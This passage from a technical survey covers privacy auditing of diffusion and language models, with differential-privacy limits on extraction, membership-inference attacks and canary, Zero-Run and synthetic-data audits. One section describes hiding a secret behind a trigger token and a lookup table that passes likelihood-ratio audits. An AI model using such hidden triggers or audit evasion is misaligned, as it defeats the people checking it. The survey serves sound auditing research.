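The small experiments support the first reading for models that continue training, because the separation came before the copies. Larger datasets delayed both. Cycling even recovered training images from models whose ordinary samples contained no copies.

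*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2026) also shows that a model can retain an image it no longer generates from ordinary prompts. The paper examined two methods that delete the weights apparently responsible for copying. Both largely stopped Stable Diffusion from reproducing memorized images when given their original captions, but a search for other inputs to the image network recovered most of the images. The same search almost never produced images that the model had not memorized, although a much longer search could have. Adjusting all of the model's weights removed the images far more reliably. The study is evidence that memorized images can remain hidden after attempts to remove them, but because Stable Diffusion had already copied these images, it doesn't show that a model memorizes an image before first generating it.

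The best evidence for a false alarm is how common the membership signal is. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) compared how well diffusion models restore training images and held-out images. Every model they tested restored its training images better, including published models trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Because all the models showed this gap, it cannot by itself identify the ones that will copy. The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels and grew with longer training and larger networks. It does not depend on whether any output is a copy, and the paper leaves open how it relates to copying.

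Developers also often stop training before copying begins. Favero and colleagues stopped training a CIFAR-10 model around when its training and held-out losses separated, and found no copies in its output. A membership signal at that point would have correctly predicted that further training would lead to copying, but the model was not trained any longer.

The CelebA timeline compares averages over groups, so it cannot settle the question for individual images. A better test would rank the training images by score divergence or diffusion loss at 65,000 steps and check whether the model copies the highest-ranked ones first. If it does, an audit could identify particular photographs at risk of being copied; otherwise, it could show only that the training run as a whole is moving toward copying.

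Until someone runs that test, an early signal matters more when the developer plans to continue training the model or release its weights, which would let others fine-tune it or search it for hidden images. The signal is a poor predictor of what users will see from a finished model that they can only prompt.

Kaiser and Kollmann's results suggest that the membership signal extends to large models, but the timing may not. Verma's model had processed each face about 45,000 times before the first copy appeared, while a model trained on web images may process most of them only a few times. The researchers say nobody has tested whether latent memorization develops on the same schedule at that scale. Many of the images that cycling recovered from Stable Diffusion were logos, product photographs and furnished rooms that recur across the web. Ordinary extraction already finds duplicated images of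 this kind.

Fine-tuning is closer to the small experiments. Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 captioned images. After 16 passes over the data, the model's outputs were about as different from the training images as those images were from one another. After 512 passes, the outputs' average similarity to the nearest training image had doubled, and some were copies. A hospital that fine-tunes a large generator on a few thousand scans therefore has more reason to act on an early membership signal than a developer who trains on hundreds of millions of images.

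## What a bound on ε says about copying

A proof that training satisfies a certain ε also limits how much the model can copy. The limit depends on ε and on how easily someone could guess the training example without the model. *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, by Che and colleagues, derives these limits for text, and part of its theory also covers near-copies of images. All these limits require an upper bound on ε, whereas an audit provides a lower bound.

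### How much one example can change a score

Counterfactual memorization compares models trained on an example x with models trained on a random substitute x′ instead. Take any score between 0 and 1 that measures how well a model fits x, such as the probability it gives to the correct next word. Then

mem(x) = (average score on x after training with x) − (average score on x after training with x′)

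The averages cover the rest of the training set and the randomness of training.

Because the score lies between 0 and 1, one can treat it as the probability that a test answers "member". Write p for the first average and q for the second. With δ = 0, differential privacy requires p ≤ e^ε · q. Applied to the answer "non-member", it also requires 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p). The gap between p and q is largest when both hold with equality, which happens at q = 1/(e^ε + 1) and p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Therefore

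mem(x) ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

At ε = 1 the cap is 0.46, so training on the example could raise its average score from 0.27 to 0.73. At ε = 8 the cap is 0.9993, which rules out almost nothing. These caps use replace-one ε, but add/remove ε gives the same caps if the comparison models leave x out without replacing it.

This derivation doesn't depend on text, so the cap also applies to scores for images. However, the score must have an upper limit, and the diffusion loss has none. An auditor could clip the loss at some value M, which would cap the average change in the clipped loss at M · tanh(ε/2).

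Che and colleagues tested the cap by fine-tuning Pythia-410m, a small open language model, with differential privacy. They used values of ε from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each canary. Measured memorization never exceeded 0.006. At most settings the cap was so high that this result is weak evidence for it, but in eight cases the cap was low enough for a violation to be visible, and none appeared. Without differential privacy, memorization rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight.

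Duplicates that stay in the training set instead lower this measure. As *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) explains, a text with many near-duplicates gets a low value because models trained without it still train on the others. Those models may reproduce it readily. In an example that Che and colleagues solve exactly, counterfactual memorization of a target falls by a factor of about 22,000 when the expected number of other copies in the data is about ten. Membership tests on single files fail on duplicated pictures for the same reason.

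For generators, a more natural score is the probability of generating the example. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) measures how much the logarithm of that probability rises when the example is in the training set. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) define the same quantity for diffusion models and relate it to the drop in diffusion loss. The rise in log probability and the drop in loss agree up to an error term, provided the loss covers all noise levels with suitable weights. Many membership tests use only the loss at step 100, which does not meet that condition.

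Sule and colleagues also looked for a way to detect copying without generating images. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as an image's pixels change. Average curvature rose with the share of copies in the output, and when copying began, the copied images had higher curvature than the others. But in a model trained on 128 faces, which eventually reproduced all of them, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

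### Guessing a secret with and without the model

Extraction has a different limit. Suppose a training document has a public opening and a secret ending. An attacker knows the rest of the training set, can query the model without limit, and then submits m guesses. Let κ be the attacker's highest possible chance of including the secret in m guesses without access to a model trained on it. If the secret is chosen uniformly at random from N values, κ = m/N.

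Any extraction method doubles as a membership test, which declares the secret a member if it appears on the list. The TPR of this test is the success rate of extraction. Its FPR is the chance that the list contains a secret the model never trained on, which is at most κ on average. The inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ then becomes

extraction success ≤ e^ε · κ + δ

Che and colleagues state the result for a whole f-DP curve. A test with a false positive rate of κ must miss at least a fraction f(κ) of members, so extraction succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(κ). With δ = 0, this upper limit is the smaller of e^ε · κ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − κ). The table gives the resulting limits.

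| Chance of guessing without the model (κ) | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 (5 bits) | 8.5% | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 1,024 (10 bits) | 0.27% | 5.3% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (20 bits) | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 0.28% |

At ε = 8, an attacker can therefore extract a 20-bit secret at most about 0.3% of the time. To keep the success rate below a chosen level r, it is enough for the secret to have

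1.44 · ε + log₂(m / r) bits

Bits here measure min-entropy, which is how improbable the secret's most likely value is. With one guess, ε = 8 and r = 1%, the secret needs 18.2 bits. Allowing 1,000 guesses raises this requirement by about 10 bits.

The limit is uninformative for guessable content. At ε = 8, it exceeds 99.9% once κ is above about 1 in 3,000. Che and colleagues construct a private procedure that reaches the limit when all values are equally likely, so no proof could lower it in general. The procedure publishes a list of m candidates that includes the true secret as often as the privacy guarantee permits.

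*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) argues that differential privacy and resistance to extraction are separate properties. It proposes measuring extraction resistance directly, by the average number of queries an attacker needs to obtain any protected sequence of a given length. Che and colleagues reconcile this separation with their own bound. For any r up to one half, if a system satisfies ε-differential privacy but an attacker still succeeds more often than r, the secret must have been fairly guessable, with κ above about e^(−ε) · r.

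They also demonstrated why κ matters in an audit. A procedure with ε = 1 processed a canary drawn from a very uneven distribution, and an attacker with four guesses recovered it 41% of the time. The four best guesses would have succeeded 35.5% of the time without the procedure's output, so most of the attacker's success was not evidence of a leak. The limit on the attacker's success rate at ε = 1 is 76%. The same attacker recovered a canary drawn from 1,024 equally likely values only 1% of the time.

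How hard a canary is to guess depends on the attacker's best guess, which may be much more probable than the value the auditor drew, so the difficulty is easy to overestimate. In one set of 240 language-model canaries, 140 seemed safe to use because the planted text was improbable, but for each of these the model before fine-tuning gave some other continuation a high enough probability to make κ too large.

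### How copies weaken the limits

If the secret appears in k training examples, adding or removing all of them counts as k changes. For δ = 0, kε replaces ε in the extraction limit. At ε = 8, each extra copy raises the required min-entropy by 11.5 bits. Keeping the chance of extraction in one guess below 1% requires 18.2 bits for one copy, 29.7 for two and 122 for ten.

DP-SGD has a positive δ, and the standard conversion for k copies multiplies it by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the new δ is about 3% for two copies and exceeds 1 for three. By this calculation, three copies remove the limit, even for a secret nobody could guess. A proof that uses the whole f-DP curve can give a tighter bound, since a single pair of ε and δ discards information about the noise.

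The cap on counterfactual memorization grows somewhat more slowly than replacing ε with kε would suggest. Che and colleagues prove that with δ = 0 the exact value is

1 − e^(−kε/2) for even k

1 − 2e^(−(k − 1)ε/2) / (e^ε + 1) for odd k

For two copies at ε = 1, the cap is 0.63, compared with 0.76 from tanh(kε/2). Each added copy can multiply a low probability of answering "member" by as much as e^ε. As that probability approaches 1, it rises more slowly, because each copy can divide the probability of answering "non-member" by at most e^ε.

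Near-duplicate images count as separate training examples, so they weaken a guarantee proved for single files but not one proved for whole clusters of near-duplicates.

### Memorization without extraction, and extraction without a low loss

Che and colleagues separate the two measures with the constructions mentioned earlier, which they prove only for text.

A model can memorize a secret that no attacker can extract. Suppose that after training on a 20-word secret, the model gives equal probability to two options for each next word, one of them correct. A model that did not train on the secret also splits its probability between two words at each point, but those words are picked at random from the vocabulary. Training on the secret therefore raises the average probability of its correct words from nearly zero to one half, so counterfactual memorization is close to 0.5. But about a million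 20-word sequences are equally likely under the trained model, and nothing in the weights distinguishes the right one, so a single guess succeeds about one time in a million.

This construction is fragile because if the model preferred the correct word even slightly at every step, always taking the most likely word would reveal the secret. To see whether a real model could learn such a pattern, the researchers trained Pythia-410m on data built to leave 256 equally plausible endings. A loss-based test perfectly separated the secrets from unseen text, but 16 guesses recovered the secret in only one of 16 cases, the rate expected from random guessing among 256 endings. It is unknown whether ordinary training data ever produce this pattern.

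The other construction hides a secret behind a trigger, a special token that appears nowhere in the document. The model outputs the secret after the trigger, but its predictions along the document's own text exactly match those of a model that never trained on the document. The scores in question use only those predictions, so they do not change.

Ordinary fine-tuning approximates this. The researchers trained two language models of about 1.5 billion parameters on texts in which the secret followed the trigger, but not on the secret's own document. The trigger recovered the secret at least 98% of the time, and the document's opening almost never did. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of five common membership tests found 8% to 23% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. For 16-token secrets, it found 94% to 98%, because the models had also learned which tokens follow one another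 within the secret. The likelihood-ratio attack detected the secrets perfectly at every length.

Even that attack fails if the secret is not in the network. The researchers put a lookup table in front of an unmodified language model. The table returned a stored secret in response to the trigger and passed all other requests to the model. The trigger retrieved the secret every time, but the likelihood-ratio attack did no better than chance.

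The lookup table would also work with an image generator. A server could return a stored photograph for one secret prompt and pass all other prompts to a generator that never trained on that photograph. Measuring the generator's diffusion loss on the photograph with its own caption would not detect the stored copy. Images can also be hidden without deliberate deception, since Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered images from Stable Diffusion after other methods had apparently removed them.

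The construction with many equally plausible endings is harder to apply to diffusion models, because they do not generate an image one token at a time. A near-copy of an image also counts as extraction, so each alternative would have to be farther from the true image than the distance threshold.

### Why an audit result cannot replace a proven ε

Neither construction contradicts the limits on copying, because neither system satisfies differential privacy with a small ε, but an audit could easily fail to detect this. For the lookup table, a loss-based audit would give an empirical ε near zero. Using that number in the formula would suggest that extraction is hardly easier than guessing, even though one prompt returns the secret every time.

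An empirical ε is only a lower bound, so it cannot replace a proven ε in these limits. Ordinary diffusion model training has no proven ε, so the limits do not apply to it, however low the audit score is.

A high audit score does not imply copying either. If an audit supports ε ≥ 8, any valid upper limit on extraction is at least as loose as the one for ε = 8. A looser limit allows for more copying but doesn't show that any occurred, and the model may have memorized just enough to reveal membership. In the 20-word example, an auditor could detect membership with near certainty even though extraction would be infeasible.

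Extraction can itself provide a lower bound on ε. If it succeeds with probability s, then with δ = 0

ε ≥ ln(s / κ)

Suppose an attacker with one guess recovers 20-bit secrets 10% of the time over many independent training runs. Before any correction for sampling error, ε must be at least 11.6. This bound is high because κ is tiny. If the secret were a shade of gray that the attacker could guess half the time without the model, even a 60% success rate would support only ε ≥ 0.2. The one-of-K audit described earlier applies similar reasoning within a single run.

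### From exact secrets to near-copies of images

The definition of κ above requires an exact match, which is unsuitable for photographs. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, had already proved a version for any kind of data and any measure of error. They assume an attacker who knows every training example except one and has some prior knowledge of the missing one, described by a probability distribution. A reconstruction succeeds if its distance from the original is at most η. Then

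κ = the highest chance that a single fixed guess lands within η of the original

and with δ = 0 reconstruction succeeds with probability at most e^ε · κ. The attacker may use the weights in any way, so this also covers near-copies that a generator produces, provided the attacker submits one picture. For a search that submits a million generated pictures without knowing which one is the copy, κ is the chance that at least one of a million guesses lands close enough.

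κ varies enormously between images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* uses a distance threshold of 0.15 for Stable Diffusion. For a 32-by-32 color image of uniform noise, κ is below 2^(−2,100), based on the volume of the region within that distance of any fixed guess. Even a proven ε of 1,000 would then make reconstruction practically impossible, although membership inference could be essentially perfect at the same ε.

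At the other extreme, suppose the attacker knows that the missing picture is a clear sky and that a plain blue rectangle would be a close enough match for one clear sky in twenty. The limit is 14% at ε = 1 and nearly 100% at ε = 8. If a crop or recompressed version of the photograph is public and lies within the threshold, κ is 1 and the limit rules out nothing. Near-duplicates elsewhere in the training set have the same effect, because the attacker is assumed to know them.

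A random border color is also much easier to guess than a whole photograph. If an answer within 0.005 of the true gray counts as correct, κ is about 1%, and a replace-one ε of 4.6 permits 99% recall of the color. The same ε would permit a far lower success rate for reconstructing the photograph, unless the photograph was also easy to guess.

Balle and colleagues prove that differential privacy can prevent an attacker who knows very little about a high-dimensional example from reconstructing it, even when ε is large. But when the attacker knows that the example is one of two candidates, exact reconstruction amounts to membership inference. They show that sufficiently strong protection against reconstruction for every such pair implies differential privacy.

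Their experiments also show that a model can hold enough information to reconstruct a picture without being able to generate one. They attacked image classifiers by training a second network to turn a classifier's weights into the missing training image. The second network recovered recognizable pictures from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 55,000 parameters. Training the classifier with differential privacy stopped the attack, even at values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference. One failed attack proves little, but the result agrees with the theory.

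### What public images reveal about a private one

An attacker trying to recover a private photograph can usually draw on public images, which show what faces, X-rays and landscapes look like. A diffusion model trained on those images stores much of this knowledge. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps. The attacker in their experiments uses the diffusion model to recover a private image from another model's training data.

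The attacker can alter the other model so that its gradient contains a training image. DP-SGD shrinks the gradient and adds Gaussian noise, which leaves the attacker with a noisy picture. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise, so the attacker starts denoising the picture at the step with a matching noise level.

The researchers measure the strength of privacy by μ, the ratio of the gradient's clipping limit to the noise. A smaller μ means more privacy. They tested 5,000 images from each of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces.

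| μ | Result of the attack |
|---|---|
| Above 20 | Much of the original image recovered |
| Around 20 | Details begin to differ, but features such as gender and overall color often remain |
| 5 or below | A plausible image, no more similar to the original than another test image |

Without a diffusion model, the attacker had only the noisy pictures. The model's training data also mattered. A model trained on ImageNet was less successful with faces and chest X-rays than with pictures like its training data, but it still gave reasonable results when privacy was weak.

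A theoretical limit can be much more pessimistic than this attack if it assumes a better-informed attacker. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) uses a list of candidate images that includes the true one, so the attacker only has to pick it out. With 256 equally likely candidates, κ is 1/256. For a single noisy gradient the limit is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At μ = 5 this gives 99%, yet at that level the diffusion attack produced unrelated pictures. The amount of noise is the same in both cases, but picking a photograph from a list takes far less information than drawing it.

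These experiments cannot establish how often a finished generator will copy, because their attacker controls the model's architecture and sees gradients during training, whereas someone who prompts a generator sees only its output. They do show why a similarity score needs a baseline. A diffusion model always returns a plausible face, and some of its features will match the target by chance. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) argues more generally that a reconstruction probability and an error threshold may reveal little about privacy on their own, because both depend heavily on the data and the measure of error.

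Schwethelm and colleagues suggest that an attacker can separate real details from invented ones by running the denoising several times with different random noise and keeping the features that recur. In one of their examples, hair color stayed consistent down to μ = 20 and gender down to μ = 5. A private photograph can therefore reveal something about a person even when the noise level prevents a near-copy, and a κ defined by pixel distance would not measure that risk.

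Nobody has a reliable way to calculate κ for a natural photograph. To estimate it, an auditor could train a generator without the picture and count how often its samples fall within the threshold. To support a limit of 1% at ε = 8 with one guess, κ would have to be below about 1 in 300,000. Establishing that at 95% confidence would take about 900,000 samples, even if none fell within the threshold. The result would apply only to guesses made by that generator, and an attacker with better public images might guess more accurately.

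## Auditing privately trained generators and released models

The limits on extraction apply only to generators with a proven ε, which researchers had trouble training in 2023. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues tried DP-SGD on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, but training diverged even at an ε of about 50. Private training now works on small images, though it considerably reduces image quality. An audit can check whether the claimed ε holds. Most image generators in use have no proven ε, and an auditor cannot plant a canary after a model's release.

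### Where private image synthesis stands

*DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve private methods on seven image datasets treated as sensitive. Many of the methods train a diffusion model or a GAN with DP-SGD. Others fit a generator to a noisy numerical summary of the private images, or add noise while producing the synthetic images. Private evolution, for example, uses noisy votes based on the private images to choose which samples from a public generator to keep.

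At very low values of ε, such as 0.2, adding noise to a compact summary gave better images than adding it to millions of gradient values. Developers often train on public images first and use the private ones only for fine-tuning. This helped when the public and private images were similar, but not always when they differed.

An auditor can add canary images to the private data for any of the twelve methods, but Dirac gradient canaries make sense only for methods that train on gradients.

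Gong and colleagues also found reasons to check a claimed ε. They argue that one published method, DP-Promise, does not strictly satisfy differential privacy. Of the twelve methods, eight state their guarantee for adding or removing an image, three for replacing one, and one for both, so the same ε did not always mean the same protection. Gong and colleagues converted all the guarantees to the add/remove kind.

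Several earlier studies judged synthetic images by training classifiers on them and reporting whichever did best on the private test images. Selecting a classifier this way uses private data without counting it toward ε. Canaries in the training set would not detect this leak, because it comes from the test images.

*A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (Dombrowski and Kainz, September 2026) reports that researchers had not yet shown private training to work at scale on high-resolution images, and that it usually makes synthetic data less useful.

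### Private GANs and private diffusion models

Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, tested how much private generators reveal in practice. They trained GANs and diffusion models on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, at proven ε values of 1, 5 and 10 and without differential privacy.

A GAN consists of a generator and a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. Only the discriminator receives real images, so only it needs DP-SGD. For the diffusion model, the researchers averaged each image's gradient over 32 noise levels before clipping it. The average varies less than a single gradient, and because clipping comes afterward, the extra noise levels do not increase the privacy loss.

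The models under attack were trained on half of MNIST, and 20 shadow models were trained on the other half. The likelihood-ratio attack on the diffusion models used the diffusion loss, and the attack on the GANs used the discriminator's output. The table also gives FID, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images (lower is better).

| Proven ε | Diffusion TPR | Diffusion FPR | ln(TPR / FPR) | Diffusion AUC | GAN AUC | Diffusion FID | GAN FID |
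|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 56% | 40% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 14.1 | 39.7 |
| 5 | 49% | 35% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 30.2 | 101.8 |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 72.9 | 183.2 |

The fourth column gives a rough estimate of ε with no correction for sampling error. This estimate is about 3% of the proven value at ε = 10, 7% at ε = 5 and a third at ε = 1.

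Much of this gap comes from the test setup. The attack flagged between 26% and 40% of non-members as members. At an FPR of 40%, even a TPR of 100% would give a ratio of only 2.5, or an estimate of 0.9. The estimate from this ratio is below 1 even for the diffusion model with no privacy protection, although that model's "non-member" guesses give an estimate of about 2.1. The images were ordinary digits, and Sebag and colleagues did not report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or lower. The private models may therefore leak considerably more about unusual images than these estimates indicate.

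The private GANs leaked less by AUC, but they also produced much worse images, so they may have learned less. With a second training schedule, the GANs reached an FID of 34.1 at ε = 5, close to the diffusion model's 30.2, and their AUC was 0.49 compared with the diffusion model's 0.55. The difference in leakage therefore seems to persist at similar image quality, though this is one dataset of simple images.

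Gong and colleagues note that developers usually discard a GAN's discriminator after training, which would leave an attacker without the score used here. A diffusion model needs its denoising network to generate images, so anyone with the released model can compute that network's loss.

Sebag and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation by proving an upper limit on TPR minus FPR that grows with how sensitive the loss is to changes in the model's weights. In their analysis, the diffusion loss multiplies the squared error in the predicted noise by 1/σ² + 1/s², where σ is the noise level and s is the spread of the pixel values. This factor is very large at low noise, which makes the limit much looser for diffusion models.

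A looser limit alone does not show that diffusion models leak more. The 1/σ² weight also normally applies to errors in the predicted clean image. An error in the predicted noise changes the clean image by only σ times as much, so the weight cancels once the error is squared. The explanation may therefore depend on how one writes the loss.

### Auditing without a coin toss

After a model's release, an auditor may still know of some images that were in the training set and others that were not. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* compares an audit based on such images to an observational study, and an audit that randomly selects which canaries to train on to a randomized drug trial. Without random assignment, members and non-members may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model.

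Suppose an auditor takes 100 photographs from a dataset that the developer used in 2022 and another 100 that people uploaded in 2026, after the training cutoff. Someone could date many of the pictures from the phones, cars and camera software, without using the generator. If this alone produced 180 correct guesses out of 200, the usual calculation would give ε ≥ 1.8, even for a training procedure that ignored its data and so had an ε of zero.

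The Zero-Run audit corrects for this with a propensity score, π(x), the probability that an image is a member given only its appearance. Let

s(x) = | ln( π(x) / (1 − π(x)) ) |

This is the evidence about membership that the picture itself provides. The model can add at most ε to it, so a guess is right with probability at most

e^(ε + s) / (1 + e^(ε + s))

One way to correct the result is to subtract the largest s from the final bound. If π ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, this costs 1.39, even if most images have a π close to 0.5. A less wasteful method tests each possible ε separately and counts each correct guess only with probability

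( 1 + e^(−ε − s) ) / ( 1 + e^(−ε) )

The chance that a guess is both correct and counted is then at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), as in the one-run audit. In the example, suppose π is 0.9 for every older photograph and 0.1 for every newer one. When testing ε = 0, the auditor counts each correct guess with probability 0.56. About 100 of the 180 correct guesses remain, the number expected from tossing a coin for each of the 200 images, so the false evidence disappears.

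If appearance reveals membership completely, no correction can recover a useful bound. The auditor must also estimate π by training a classifier to separate members from non-members. The classifier's inputs should come from an unrelated network, because using the audited model's losses would count real leakage as a difference in appearance. If the classifier misses a real difference, the reported ε may be too high. The auditor cannot prove that the classifier found every difference, but someone who trains a better classifier can refute the estimate.

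### Results on CIFAR-10 classifiers

The researchers tested the method on four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 without differential privacy, using generated pictures as non-members. Pictures from a GAN looked realistic, but a classifier separated them from real photographs with an AUC of 0.915 to 0.975, which left too little overlap for a meaningful bound. The researchers then made 104,000 pictures with a diffusion model and selected 50,000 that matched the variety and difficulty of the real ones. This lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.68.

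They reported the results as lower bounds on μ, another measure of privacy loss. If a procedure has a privacy parameter μ, detecting whether one example was used is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means μ apart. A μ of 0.6 corresponds to an ε of about 2.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and limits the TPR to about 4% at an FPR of 1%. The ranges below cover four ways of estimating π.

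| Classifier | Weights trained on CIFAR-10 | Lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, only a simple last layer trained | 20,490 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Pretrained, all layers trained | 66.9 million | 0.43–0.51 |
| Trained from scratch | 66.9 million | 0.58–0.62 |
| Pretrained, only a larger final section trained | 16.8 million | 0.59–0.65 |

For most of training, an audit with real held-out photographs gave higher bounds, so the correction seems to have been conservative here. The four estimates of π also agreed closely, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one faulty classifier.

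The same approach might work poorly on an image generator if the non-members are generated images. Verma and colleagues found that a diffusion model's own samples had almost the same score divergence as its training images. If such samples also had a low loss, the auditor could not separate them from members, and the bound would be close to zero even if the model had memorized its training set. Real photographs from a similar source would be better non-members.

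Even a test set that looks random may need the propensity score correction. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, a classifier could separate training images from supposedly equivalent test images with an AUC of up to 0.847. The collection also contains series of nearly identical frames, so some non-members have near-duplicates in the training set. The propensity score cannot correct for these near-duplicates, because the two groups can still look alike on average.

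### Testing a closed image generator

A Zero-Run audit still needs a membership score, and users of a commercial image service cannot compute a diffusion loss. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use only prompts and generated pictures to infer membership. They expect a model that trained on a picture to produce similar output even when the picture's caption changes slightly.

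The method uses a language model to rewrite the picture's caption in three ways, changing the wording, the style, or some of the content. It generates ten images from each new caption and measures their similarity to the original picture with CLIP, a network that represents images and text as lists of numbers. It keeps the highest similarities and subtracts the original caption's score from them. If the picture has no caption, a captioning model supplies one.

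The table compares this attack with a test based on the diffusion loss and with two earlier attacks. The TPR is measured at an FPR of at most 5%.

| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.4, AUC | Stable Diffusion 1.4, TPR | Stable Diffusion 3.5, AUC | Stable Diffusion 3.5, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion loss | 0.53 | 6.5% | 0.42 | 1.2% |
| Reconstruction | 0.61 | 14.4% | 0.47 | 1.5% |
| DRC | 0.56 | 9.1% | 0.60 | 12.5% |
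| Caption changes | 0.66 | 15.8% | 0.67 | 18.3% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the new attack's TPR exceeds the reconstruction attack's by less than the variation between repeated runs, which was about four percentage points. The loss-based attack identified barely more members than guessing would. It worked far better on small CIFAR-10 models, which process each image many more times during training.

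For version 3.5 and the closed models, Qi and colleagues took members from LAION-2B, a web dataset, and non-members from Flickr photographs published after January 1, 2025. This before-and-after design can bias an audit. They filtered the images to make the two groups similar and report that a classifier could barely tell them apart.

Still, two earlier attacks, the loss test and SecMIA, did clearly worse than guessing, with AUCs of 0.42 and 0.35. This suggests that the LAION pictures were harder for the model to restore for reasons unrelated to membership. The same difference could help or hurt the new attack.

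Qi and colleagues also report that their attack outperformed earlier black-box methods on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. The membership labels for these models are uncertain because the developers have not published full lists of their training images, so an outsider cannot confirm that a given LAION picture was among them.

Combining evidence across pictures made the test much stronger, with an AUC above 0.95 for sets of 30 images. This may help a photographer find out whether a developer used a whole portfolio. But a small bias in each picture also adds up across the set. Because CLIP mainly compares content, a high score does not mean that the model produced a near-copy.

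### Audits that use only synthetic data

A hospital may release generated scans but keep the generator private. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing this kind of release using only the synthetic data, the training data and a held-out set. They developed the method for text.

The data owner randomly assigns each person's records to the training set or the held-out set, then produces the synthetic data from the training set alone. The auditor lists details that are rare in the original records, such as a phone number that belongs to one person, and looks for them in the synthetic data. A match with a held-out record is a phantom, because the generator never received that record. In one set of financial texts, 271 of 763 matches with personal information were phantoms, so counting all matches would have greatly overstated the leak.

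The random split replaces the coin toss for canaries, with every real record as a possible canary. If a share p of the records went into training, then under ε-differential privacy a record flagged as a member really is one with probability at most

p / ( p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε) )

With p = 0.5, this is the same limit as in the one-run audit. With p = 0.8, a flagged record is a member 80% of the time by chance and at most 92% at ε = 1. The owner can therefore use an existing held-out set of any size, provided the split was random.

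For scans, the auditor could count a match when a generated image is close enough to a real one. Suppose a hospital trains on a random half of its patients, and the released images closely match 40 patients from that half and 10 from the other. About 10 of the 40 matches would probably have occurred without training on those patients. If the auditor guesses that all 50 matched patients were in the training half, 40 guesses are correct, which supports ε ≥ 0.77.

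This version measures copying more directly than a loss-based test, and the held-out patients provide the baseline that a similarity threshold otherwise lacks. However, it covers only the released images, and the generator might produce more copies if someone kept sampling.

In text experiments without differential privacy, Amin and colleagues obtained tighter results than Meeus and colleagues' method, which needs canaries and extra models. When the text was generated with differential privacy, they still found many matches, but most were phantoms. Ponomareva and colleagues' guide recommends auditing synthetic data empirically before using or sharing it, even if its generator has a proven ε.

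### Fingerprints in medical images

Dombrowski and Kainz extend their earlier gray-circle experiment to larger datasets and prompted models. They add an artificial feature, or fingerprint, to selected scans before training and again use two classifiers to check generated images for the fingerprint and the original patient.

When the training set had 875 chest X-rays, 47 of 30,000 generated images reproduced the marked scan. If the model had generated every training scan equally often, about 34 images would have reproduced it. The count fell to five with 1,750 scans, one with 3,500 and zero with 7,001 or more.

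A count of zero copies may only mean that the sample was too small, so Dombrowski and Kainz also measure t′, the highest noise level from which the model still restores the marked scan. The model trained on 3,500 scans produced a copy and had a t′ of 0.67. The model trained on 7,001 scans had a t′ of 0.72, so it could restore the marked scan from heavy noise even though none of its 30,000 samples reproduced it. They compare t′ to the privacy budget in differential privacy, but t′ does not bound ε because no coin toss decided whether the marked scan was included in training.

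The prompt had a large effect. In another dataset, of about 38,000 X-rays, the researchers put the same fingerprint on 20 scans with unusual written reports and used those reports as prompts. They generated enough images that a model reproducing its training data in proportion would be expected to produce 200 fingerprints. They found 195, and 180 of those also showed the original patient. With 20 scans whose reports were common, they found none.

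A fingerprint on a single scan never reappeared in the output under any kind of prompt. An auditor who plants one copy of an image and searches only the output may therefore find nothing, even if the model's loss on that image would reveal that it was in the training set.

### Who can run which audit

| Audit | Who can run it | What it requires | Lower bound on ε? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-run canary audit | Developer, or an outside evaluator with the developer's cooperation | Coin tosses before training and a score from the model | Yes |
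| Synthetic-data audit | Owner of the private data | A random held-out set and the generated data | Yes |
| Zero-Run audit | Outside evaluator | Known members, similar non-members and a score from the model | Yes, if the propensity scores are accurate or cautious |
| Caption-change attack | Anyone who can send prompts | Candidate pictures and a fair comparison group | Not by itself |
| Medical fingerprints | Developer | Marked training images and trained classifiers | No |
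| Trace in a whole collection | Rights holder | Marking the images before publication, then generating images with the suspect model | No |

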